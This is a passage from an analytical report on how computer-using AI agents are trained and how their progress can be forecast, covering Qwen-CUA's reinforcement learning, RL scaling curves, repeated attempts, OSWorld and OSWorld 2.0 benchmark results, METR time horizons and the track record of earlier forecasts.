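Training this way requires software that a program can reset and inspect. The researchers built imitations of popular web services, whose contents they could set before each attempt and check afterwards. They also installed everyday and professional desktop programs on isolated virtual computers, which they filled with realistic files. The system had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors and could run tens of thousands of these environments at once.

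They then built about 40,000 tasks, each with an instruction, a starting state and a program that checks the result. Some tasks teach the model to operate a particular application. In others, the instruction leaves out something necessary, and the model has to ask a simulated user for it. The longest tasks consist of several dependent phases. The researchers check and save the state at the end of each phase, so they can build and test a long workflow one part at a time.

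For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, and the checking program scores each one between 0 and 1. Training then favours the above-average attempts, as on HyperTrack. Here, though, the reward depends only on the final state of the software, so any route that works is rewarded. Every action in an attempt gets the same reward, which makes it hard to identify the one that mattered.

The developers repeated the following cycle several times.

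1. They look for tasks and types of software at which the current model fails.
2. Stronger teacher models attempt the failed tasks again, people record new demonstrations, and the developers collect more data on weak areas.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same earlier model on the new mixture, instead of continuing from the last agent.
4. The fine-tuned model attempts each candidate task eight times. The developers keep the tasks at which it succeeds at least once but not every time.
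5. They train it on those tasks with reinforcement learning, and the result is the starting point for the next round of analysis.

Qwen-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, compared with 73.3% for Qwen3.7. On the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA completed 18.5%, compared with 2.5% for Qwen3.7, and took an average of 219 turns per task. Under the independence formula, completing 18.5% of tasks at 219 turns each corresponds to 99.2% reliability per turn, and 99.7% would be enough to complete about half.

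These gains cannot be traced to a single cause. One chart in *Qwen-CUA* shows performance growing with model size, the number of tasks and the amount of infrastructure, but all three increased together. Another shows scores at successive stages of development, between which the developers also changed the teacher models, demonstrations and task selection. They warn against reading that chart's slope as controlled scaling behaviour.

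The final round of reinforcement learning raised the average score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates, but the score then fell to 0.762 after 1,000. The developers chose the highest-scoring version, which slightly overstates the gain. Most of the final model's ability was therefore present before this round, although earlier rounds of reinforcement learning may have contributed to it indirectly.

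The other comparison is with Qwen-CUA-Max, which applies the same recipe to a model with over a trillion parameters, at least 2.5 times as many as the smaller model. It scored 87.6% on OSWorld-Verified, completing about five more tasks than the smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. On OSWorld 2.0, the larger model completed 21.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the smaller one, and scored 53.3% with partial credit, compared with 48.4%. Two model sizes are too few to fit a scaling curve, but the larger gain in partial credit suggests that size still helps on long tasks.

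### A curve that levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out a much more controlled study of reinforcement learning, though on maths and code problems instead of software use. Their experiments took more than 400,000 hours of processing on graphics chips. For a fixed model and fixed training data, they fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved:

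R = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the score before reinforcement learning, and R_max is the ceiling that the score approaches as the compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B were 1, the model would have made 91% of the gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times.

The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that levels off, when compute is on a logarithmic axis. The researchers also tried a power law for the score and found the sigmoid much more stable. Once C is well above C_mid, though, the sigmoid's remaining distance to the ceiling roughly follows a power law, C^(−B), as does the distance between a language model's loss and its floor. Tuyls and colleagues' curve for NetHack scores is the same formula with R_0 set to zero.

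Khatri and colleagues tested the curve's forecasts. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000. These forecasts reach only two to three times as many hours as the fits used. The researchers also left out the first 1,500 hours because including them made the fits less stable.

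The ceiling depends partly on how the model is trained. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised R_max from 0.52 to 0.61. Changes to the training loss also raised it, while several other popular adjustments mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. Some methods that performed better with small compute budgets had lower ceilings, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs may pick the wrong one. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover this work, a larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

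Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a theoretical explanation for curves of this kind. In their account, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model chooses each strategy it already has, and gains slow once the model nearly always chooses one that works. They derive both a sigmoid and a log-linear trend as approximations over limited ranges of compute, and find that the reliability of forecasts varies with the training data and the kind of problem.

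Neither group trained agents in live software, where a model may take hundreds of actions to earn one reward. Qwen-CUA's held-out score rose and then flattened in its final run, as the sigmoid would predict, but the change from 0.770 to 0.762 could also be noise. The formula also assumes that the model and tasks stay the same, but Qwen-CUA's developers replaced the tasks between rounds, which may have raised the ceiling each time. A developer who keeps adding harder tasks could see steady progress across runs even if each run levels off.

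### Several attempts at the same task

An agent can also complete more tasks without further training if it makes several attempts and submits the best one. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2026, first released in October 2025), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues tested this on 361 OSWorld tasks. Their agent uses OpenAI's GPT-5 and can write code as well as click.

Choosing the best attempt is the difficult part because each one is a long series of screenshots. A vision-language model first compares the screens before and after every action, using an enlarged view of the area around the pointer, and describes what changed. A second model reads these descriptions for all the attempts, together with the first and last screens, and picks one attempt.

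| Attempts per task | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.6 |
| 2 | 64.7 |
| 3 | 66.1 |
| 4 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 66.9 |
| 10 | 69.9 |

Ten attempts added 7.3 points. The dip at five attempts amounts to only about four tasks, and another experiment in the paper gives 66.5% for four attempts with the same model, so differences of a point or two mean little. The trend is roughly log-linear, and the returns are modest for the price. One attempt costs an average of $0.72, so ten cost $7.20 per task on average, plus the cost of choosing between them.

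At least one of four attempts succeeded on 74.7% of tasks, compared with the 98% expected if every attempt at every task had the same independent 62.6% chance of success. The paper's results for ten attempts imply that the agent always succeeded on about 128 tasks, sometimes on 159, and never on about 74. More attempts can mainly help with the tasks it sometimes completed. A perfect choice among the ten attempts would have completed about 80% of tasks, and using the judge to choose achieved a little under half of that possible gain.

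In 35 of the 159 mixed cases, the judge picked an attempt that OSWorld marked as a failure, but human reviewers found that only 12 of these choices were real mistakes. The other 23 attempts had solved the task in a way that the checking program did not recognise. Alternative routes are therefore a problem in live tests too, though a smaller one than in tests on recordings. Most of the real mistakes came from errors in the written accounts of the attempts, such as a missed minus sign in a photo-editing setting.

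More attempts did not fully make up for a weaker model. GPT-5 Mini rose from 49.8% to 60.2% with ten attempts, which was still below GPT-5's average for a single attempt. The best result, 72.6%, came from five attempts each by GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to fail on different tasks. Qwen-CUA later exceeded this score on OSWorld-Verified without choosing between attempts, though scores on the two versions of the benchmark are not strictly comparable.

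The method also requires a way to start each attempt afresh. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues could copy a virtual computer and run the attempts separately. On a person's own computer, ten attempts to book a flight could result in ten bookings.

Gains from repeated attempts and from reinforcement learning may overlap. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on maths often raised the share of problems that a model solved at the first attempt but lowered the share that it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per problem across 16 answers, down from 3.24. However, both success rates improved on one planning task that the original model rarely solved. Adding the gain from training to the gain from sampling measured before training could therefore overstate their combined effect.

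### What recorded actions contribute

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce, and recorded actions help to provide them. Qwen-CUA's filter shows how much this matters. If a model has a probability p of completing a task, the task passes the eight-attempt filter with probability

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

Reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against others at the same task needs both successes and failures to learn from. The chance that eight independent attempts include both is 99% for a task that the model completes half the time, 34% at a success rate of 5%, and 8% at a rate of 1%. Tasks that the model never completes contribute nothing to training. In Minecraft, pretraining on video supplied the early successes that reinforcement learning needed.

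In Cheng and colleagues' theory, imitation reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens any rewarded strategy in proportion to how often the model already used it. A demonstration can therefore introduce a method that the model would hardly ever try. In their experiments, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers by the original model, but those strategies may have been rare rather than new for the original model.

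Some of the recordings made for Qwen-CUA show people working in computer-aided design programs and Blender. Its developers think an agent is unlikely to discover the expertise these programs require from occasional rewards alone. The recordings also show people recovering from errors and checking their work, which shorter, tidier demonstrations often leave out.

Reward-based training then gives the model experience that recordings cannot. The model practises on the screens that its own mistakes produce, earns reward for routes that no annotator took, and loses reward if it spoils a finished task by carrying on. Offline accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model handles these situations, which helps explain why step accuracy is only loosely related to task completion.

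*Qwen-CUA* does not report how many human recordings the developers used or how the agent would have performed without them. Teacher models also produced part of the imitation data, so even the fine-tuning stage does not measure the value of human recordings. The balance between recordings and practice probably varies by program. A popular web service is worth copying in a form that a program can reset and check, and a few recordings may be enough for an agent to start practicing on that copy. There may be no such copy of a company's internal software, and recordings of the staff who use it could be the only training material.

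## What the evidence implies for forecasting computer-using agents

Forecasts of when agents will be able to do a given kind of computer work can start from training compute, the performance of earlier agents, or general measures of what language models can do. Each starting point requires a different assumption, and some of these assumptions have better evidence than others.

### Three methods and their assumptions

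The most ambitious method combines two fitted curves. The first is a scaling law that predicts loss from planned compute, and the second predicts the share of tasks completed from that loss. The forecaster has to assume that both curves hold beyond the training runs used to fit them. Tuyls and colleagues had both curves for NetHack, and their forecasts held for runs with up to about seven times the largest compute budget used in the fit. For office software, nobody appears to have published either curve. Most studies report step accuracy instead of loss, and step accuracy predicts task completion only loosely. It is also unclear which compute to count for an agent that began as a vision-language model.

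Extending a trend is much simpler. The forecaster plots the best score, or the length of the tasks that agents can finish, against time and continues the line. This requires no knowledge of how developers trained the agents, but it assumes that the test stays the same and that the causes of past progress, such as compute, recordings, better methods and money, keep growing as before. The forecaster cannot tell from the line whether developers will run out of one of these causes.

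A forecaster can also predict agent scores from tests that involve no agents. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. A few numbers turned out to summarise most of what these models could do, and families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. If a single number S describes a model's ability, the simplest version of the method is

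ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·S

where p is the agent's success rate and a and b are fitted constants. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. Ruan reports that simpler tests precisely predicted how well GPT-4 and other models performed as agents. The method assumes that the agent's task depends on the same abilities as the simpler tests.

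Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods by testing how well each predicted the known scores of 38 models. They then used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from people's choices between pairs of answers, and used the rating to predict its score as an agent. They forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, at the beginning of 2026. Pimpale and colleagues worried that this forecast was too conservative, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about six points lower, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

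That is a respectable result for a forecast made about ten months ahead, but it concerns code, and computer use also requires skills that general tests may miss. In July 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified on its own and 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right place to click (Yutori, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, 2026, a copy of the official results). The large model apparently had much of the planning ability it needed, but general tests could not have shown how often it would click in the wrong place.

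### OSWorld since 2024

When OSWorld launched in April 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%, according to the *OSWorld* website. The table shows the best official results, as percentages, since the developers revised the benchmark in July 2025. Models in the middle column worked only through the screen. The last column also includes systems that could run code or choose among several attempts.

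| By | Best model alone | Best result of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | 43.9 | 56.0 |
| End of October 2025 | 62.9 | 69.9 |
| End of January 2026 | 63.3 | 72.6 |
| End of April 2026 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 7 August 2026 | 86.0 | 90.2 |

In December 2025, the system that chose among ten attempts by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the first official score above the human baseline. Single models passed the baseline in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August. Qwen-CUA's developers report a score of 86.2%, which is not on the official list.

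The human baseline is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The testers were college students, and some were probably using unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. They also worked on the original tasks, before the developers corrected many of the errors in them, so people might now do better.

Epoch AI examined every task in a recent version of OSWorld and concluded that a near-perfect score would mean an agent can do simple, realistic jobs in common open-source programs. A typical request is to fill the background of an open picture with green. The median task takes six actions (clicks, text entries or keyboard commands), and about 12% of tasks take more than 20.

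An agent can also avoid much of the clicking. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In another 30%, scripts can replace much of the work in the graphical interface. For example, an agent can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python instead of selecting them one at a time. A rising score may therefore come from better programming, which a model can learn without recorded clicks.

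OSWorld's July 2025 revision also altered most of the instructions, and the developers have since changed another 10%. About 10% of tasks depend on live websites. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, including wrong answers and checks that are too strict or too lenient. At 90.2%, the best system is close to the point where further gains would mostly reflect those errors, so OSWorld is now of little use for forecasting the strongest agents.

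### Longer work in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original. To submit an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read a guide, match receipts in an email account with bank charges, recover an employee's details from an earlier report, and respond to an email that arrives while it works.

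Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. The table shows results from the benchmark's launch in June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps. The first three agents could send several actions at once.

| Agent | Tasks completed (%) | Partial score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
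| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6 | 22.1 | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 21.5 | $4 |

Partial-credit scores and full-completion rates are easy to confuse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 72.6% with partial credit, which should be compared with the earlier partial-credit score of 54.8%, not the full-completion rate of 20.6%. A forecaster also can't convert one measure into the other. GPT-5.5, for example, has a slightly higher partial-credit score than Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts only full completion, which is the better measure for anyone who wants to hand over a whole job. Qwen-CUA-Max fully completes 21.2% of tasks, a lead of less than one task over Opus 4.8.

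Even full-completion scores are not always comparable. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) has its own tool for running commands, in addition to the mouse and keyboard. That evaluation also used a Qwen model to play the user and judge open-ended results, whereas the original experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Model judgments make up about 12% of the total score, so the choice of judge could change a result slightly.

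Longer tasks alone could explain much of the drop in success rates from OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0. Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, which take agents about 30 steps. If steps were independent, that would mean 99.4% reliability per step and 32% success on a 190-step task. Opus 4.8 averaged 190 steps in OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time, and it completed 18.5% of the tasks. The rest of the drop is presumably because the tasks are harder in other ways. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived midway, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes.

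Price matters when forecasting actual use. Opus 4.8 costs $72 per attempt and succeeds 20.6% of the time, so each completed task costs about $350, not counting the cost of identifying failures. Even if it succeeded every time, it would cost about $45 for each hour of human work it replaced.

### The length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to nine benchmarks with a formula that amounts to

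ln(p / (1 − p)) = β·log₂(h / t)

when there is no credit for lucky guesses. Here p is the success rate, t is the task's human time, h is the model's horizon, and β says how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. At β = 0.6, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.8.

In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, about two years behind. Mouse errors may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld reports them in 75% of the failures examined. They probably don't explain all of it, because agents were also far behind on WebArena, where they can read web pages as text.

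METR has little confidence in the OSWorld estimate. It had only overall scores for that benchmark, so it could not measure β and instead assumed the average from its software tasks. It also had too few benchmarks in domains with short horizons to tell whether computer use would catch up.

The launch of OSWorld 2.0 allows a rough update. Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of a set of tasks with a median length of two minutes and 20.6% of a set with a median length of 96 minutes. If every task had the median length of its set, the formula would give β = 0.53, close to METR's assumption, and a horizon of about 17 minutes. METR's comparison implies a horizon of one to two minutes in March 2025. The horizon would then have doubled three or four times in 15 months, or about once every four to five months. That is within the range METR found for software and reasoning, and faster than the 196-day doubling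 time that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for software-related tasks since 2019.

The estimate is crude, and the results within OSWorld 2.0 don't fit it well. A horizon of 17 minutes and this β would imply that an agent completes 32% to 39% of tasks lasting 30 to 45 minutes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which are somewhat weaker than Opus 4.8, completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model in that analysis completed a task longer than 163 minutes, although the formula predicts about 14% success on a three-hour task. Tasks that people found easy were often hard for agents. Task length is useful for an order-of-magnitude forecast, but it isn't enough to predict whether an agent will complete a particular two-hour task.

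A time horizon measured on software tasks is an even worse guide to office work. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that the best systems at the time scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, whose tasks took people a median of only 112 seconds. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

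### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several groups published forecasts early enough to check. The table compares these forecasts with the best scores achieved by each deadline, in per cent. For OSWorld, "mid-2025" includes August.

| Forecast | Benchmark and date | Forecast score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60 | 72.6 |
| *AI 2027* | OSWorld, mid-2025 | 65 | 60.8 |
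| AI Digest survey, median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88 | 80.9 |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85 | 74.5 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 | 87 | 80.9 |

All three coding forecasts were too high. The survey's OSWorld forecast was too low by about 13 points, although its 421 participants mostly expected rapid progress in AI. When they made their forecasts, the best score was 24.5%. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that the more cautious participants expected agents to struggle with images. Probably few of them knew how many tasks an agent could solve without looking much at the screen. Participants judged their uncertainty well, as 86% of those who gave an 80% range for OSWorld included the correct value.

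The latest estimate on a Metaculus question about the same score is 71.9%, which is almost exactly right. But it comes from only 12 forecasters, and an estimate made close to the deadline mostly reflects the scores already on the leaderboard.

The scenario of AI development in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) relied heavily on straight-line trends for 2025 and 2026. A footnote forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged progress to be weeks behind this forecast. The leading score was 60.8% at the end of August and passed 65% in early October.

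The length of the delay depends on when "mid-2025" ends. The scenario appeared at the beginning of April. If "mid-2025" runs to the end of August, agents took six months to do what the forecast expected in five. If it ends in June, they took twice as long as expected. The revision of OSWorld makes the delay harder to judge, because some scores changed by more than the August shortfall of about four points. On the new version, Operator's score fell from 38% to 31%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 28% to 36%.

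*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. This average also covers revenue, company valuations and computing power, so it doesn't measure computer use alone.

Extrapolating from past OSWorld scores would have had mixed success. Between April 2024 and about the end of that year, the best score rose from 12.2% to 24.5%. Continuing that trend in percentage points would have given about 42% for the end of 2025, and continuing it in log-odds about 52%, both well below the actual 72.6%. Extending the faster log-odds trend of 2025, about 2.2 a year, gives 91% for late July 2026, very close to the leading system's actual score of 90.2%.

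At the same rate, the best completion score on OSWorld 2.0 would rise from 20.6% in June 2026 to about 70% in June 2027. The task-length method gives a lower figure of 48% to 56%, assuming that the horizon keeps doubling every four to five months and that β is 0.53. The two methods draw on much of the same data, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Anyone can check these forecasts within a year, and a result below 40% would suggest that performance on long office tasks is not following the earlier trend.

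### The same data under three curves

Trends over time don't show what more data would achieve, which is what a buyer of recordings wants to know. AndroidControl's extrapolations ranged from millions to billions of episodes because curves that agree within the measured range can diverge quickly beyond it.

Suppose a model gets 84% of steps right after training on 1,000 episodes and 90% after 10,000. Three different curves pass through both points.

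- With a power law in the error, the share of wrong steps falls by the same proportion each time. It went from 16% to 10%, so another tenfold increase in data brings it to 6.25%.
- With a log-linear trend, accuracy rises by another 6 points, to 96%.
- With a curve that levels off, 8% of steps stay wrong however much data the model gets. The rest of the error fell from 8 points to 2 and now falls to 0.5, so accuracy reaches 91.5%.

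The table shows the share of 20-step tasks that the model would complete if its steps were independent. The last column also assumes that the model undoes half of its mistakes.

| Episodes and curve | Steps correct (%) | 20-step tasks (%) | With half of mistakes undone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes | 90.0 | 12 | 36 |
| 100,000, levels off | 91.5 | 17 | 42 |
| 100,000, power law in error | 93.8 | 28 | 53 |
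| 100,000, log-linear | 96.0 | 44 | 67 |

Adding 90,000 episodes would raise success on these tasks by 5, 15 or 32 percentage points, depending on which curve is used for the forecast. After another tenfold increase in episodes, the curve that levels off gives 18% success and the power law gives 45%, while the log-linear trend gives an impossible step accuracy of 102%.

Testing the model at more points between 1,000 and 10,000 episodes would hardly help distinguish the three curves. At about 3,200 episodes, they predict step accuracies of 87.0%, 87.4% and 88.0%. A test of 8,000 steps has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is too large to tell the power law from the log-linear trend. A single training run on 50,000 episodes would be far more informative than several more small ones.

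In this example, a model that learns to undo half of its mistakes completes 36% of the tasks with the original 10,000 episodes. Without recovery, it would complete fewer under the power law even with ten times the data. The 8% floor would matter less in live software if it came from tests that reject valid alternative routes.

### What would change the forecast

The best forecasting method depends on where agents get their skill. If action pretraining scales like text pretraining, forecasters should track how much compute developers use to train on screen video and how far the loss falls. Standard Intelligence's claim that compute now limits FDM-1 more than data does would become very important. AndroidControl's estimates would matter less, because video would replace most of the recorded demonstrations. Computer use could then improve quickly even in a year when general models did not.

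Agents may instead inherit most of their progress from general models. If so, computer-use scores would rise with each new release, and general tests would predict them well once the models could click reliably. The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* fit this account, because remembering constraints and checking finished work are skills that also matter outside graphical interfaces. GPT-5.5 also devoted 78% of its effort there to code, programming interfaces and files. Holo3, a specialised model with 35 billion parameters, is evidence against this account. It scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified in April 2026, when no general model on the official list had scored above 73.1%.

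Qwen-CUA's methods suggest that training in live software could also come to dominate. Progress would then depend on the supply of programs that can be reset and tasks that can be checked automatically, so a forecaster should expect faster progress on popular software than on a company's internal systems. Benchmarks would overstate how useful agents are, because they consist of the same kind of tasks. METR gives this as a reason to expect real work to be harder than any benchmark, since developers can readily use reinforcement learning to improve performance on tasks that are easy to run and score.

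One experiment could distinguish between these accounts. A developer would start with a general model and fine-tune it just enough to produce clicks. It would then pretrain copies on three widely spaced amounts of screen video and leave others without this pretraining. Both kinds of copies would be given three different amounts of live training. Every version would attempt the same long tasks, half in software that has a practice copy and half in software that appeared in neither the video nor the live training. The developer would then repeat the experiment with the next general model.

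| Main source of skill | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Action pretraining | Success rises steadily with the amount of video, including in unfamiliar software, and the smaller runs predict the largest |
| General models | The newer model starts far ahead, and further training adds little to either one |
| Live training | Most of the gain comes from practice, and it is much larger in the practised software |

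The patterns could also appear together, and the sizes of the gains would then show how much weight to give each forecasting method. Qwen-CUA's developers could provide some of this evidence by training a version without human recordings. Standard Intelligence could provide more by giving several sizes of FDM-1 the same instruction tuning, then reporting each model's loss on recorded computer use and its full-completion score on OSWorld 2.0. That would be the first public test of whether a lower loss leads to more finished work.
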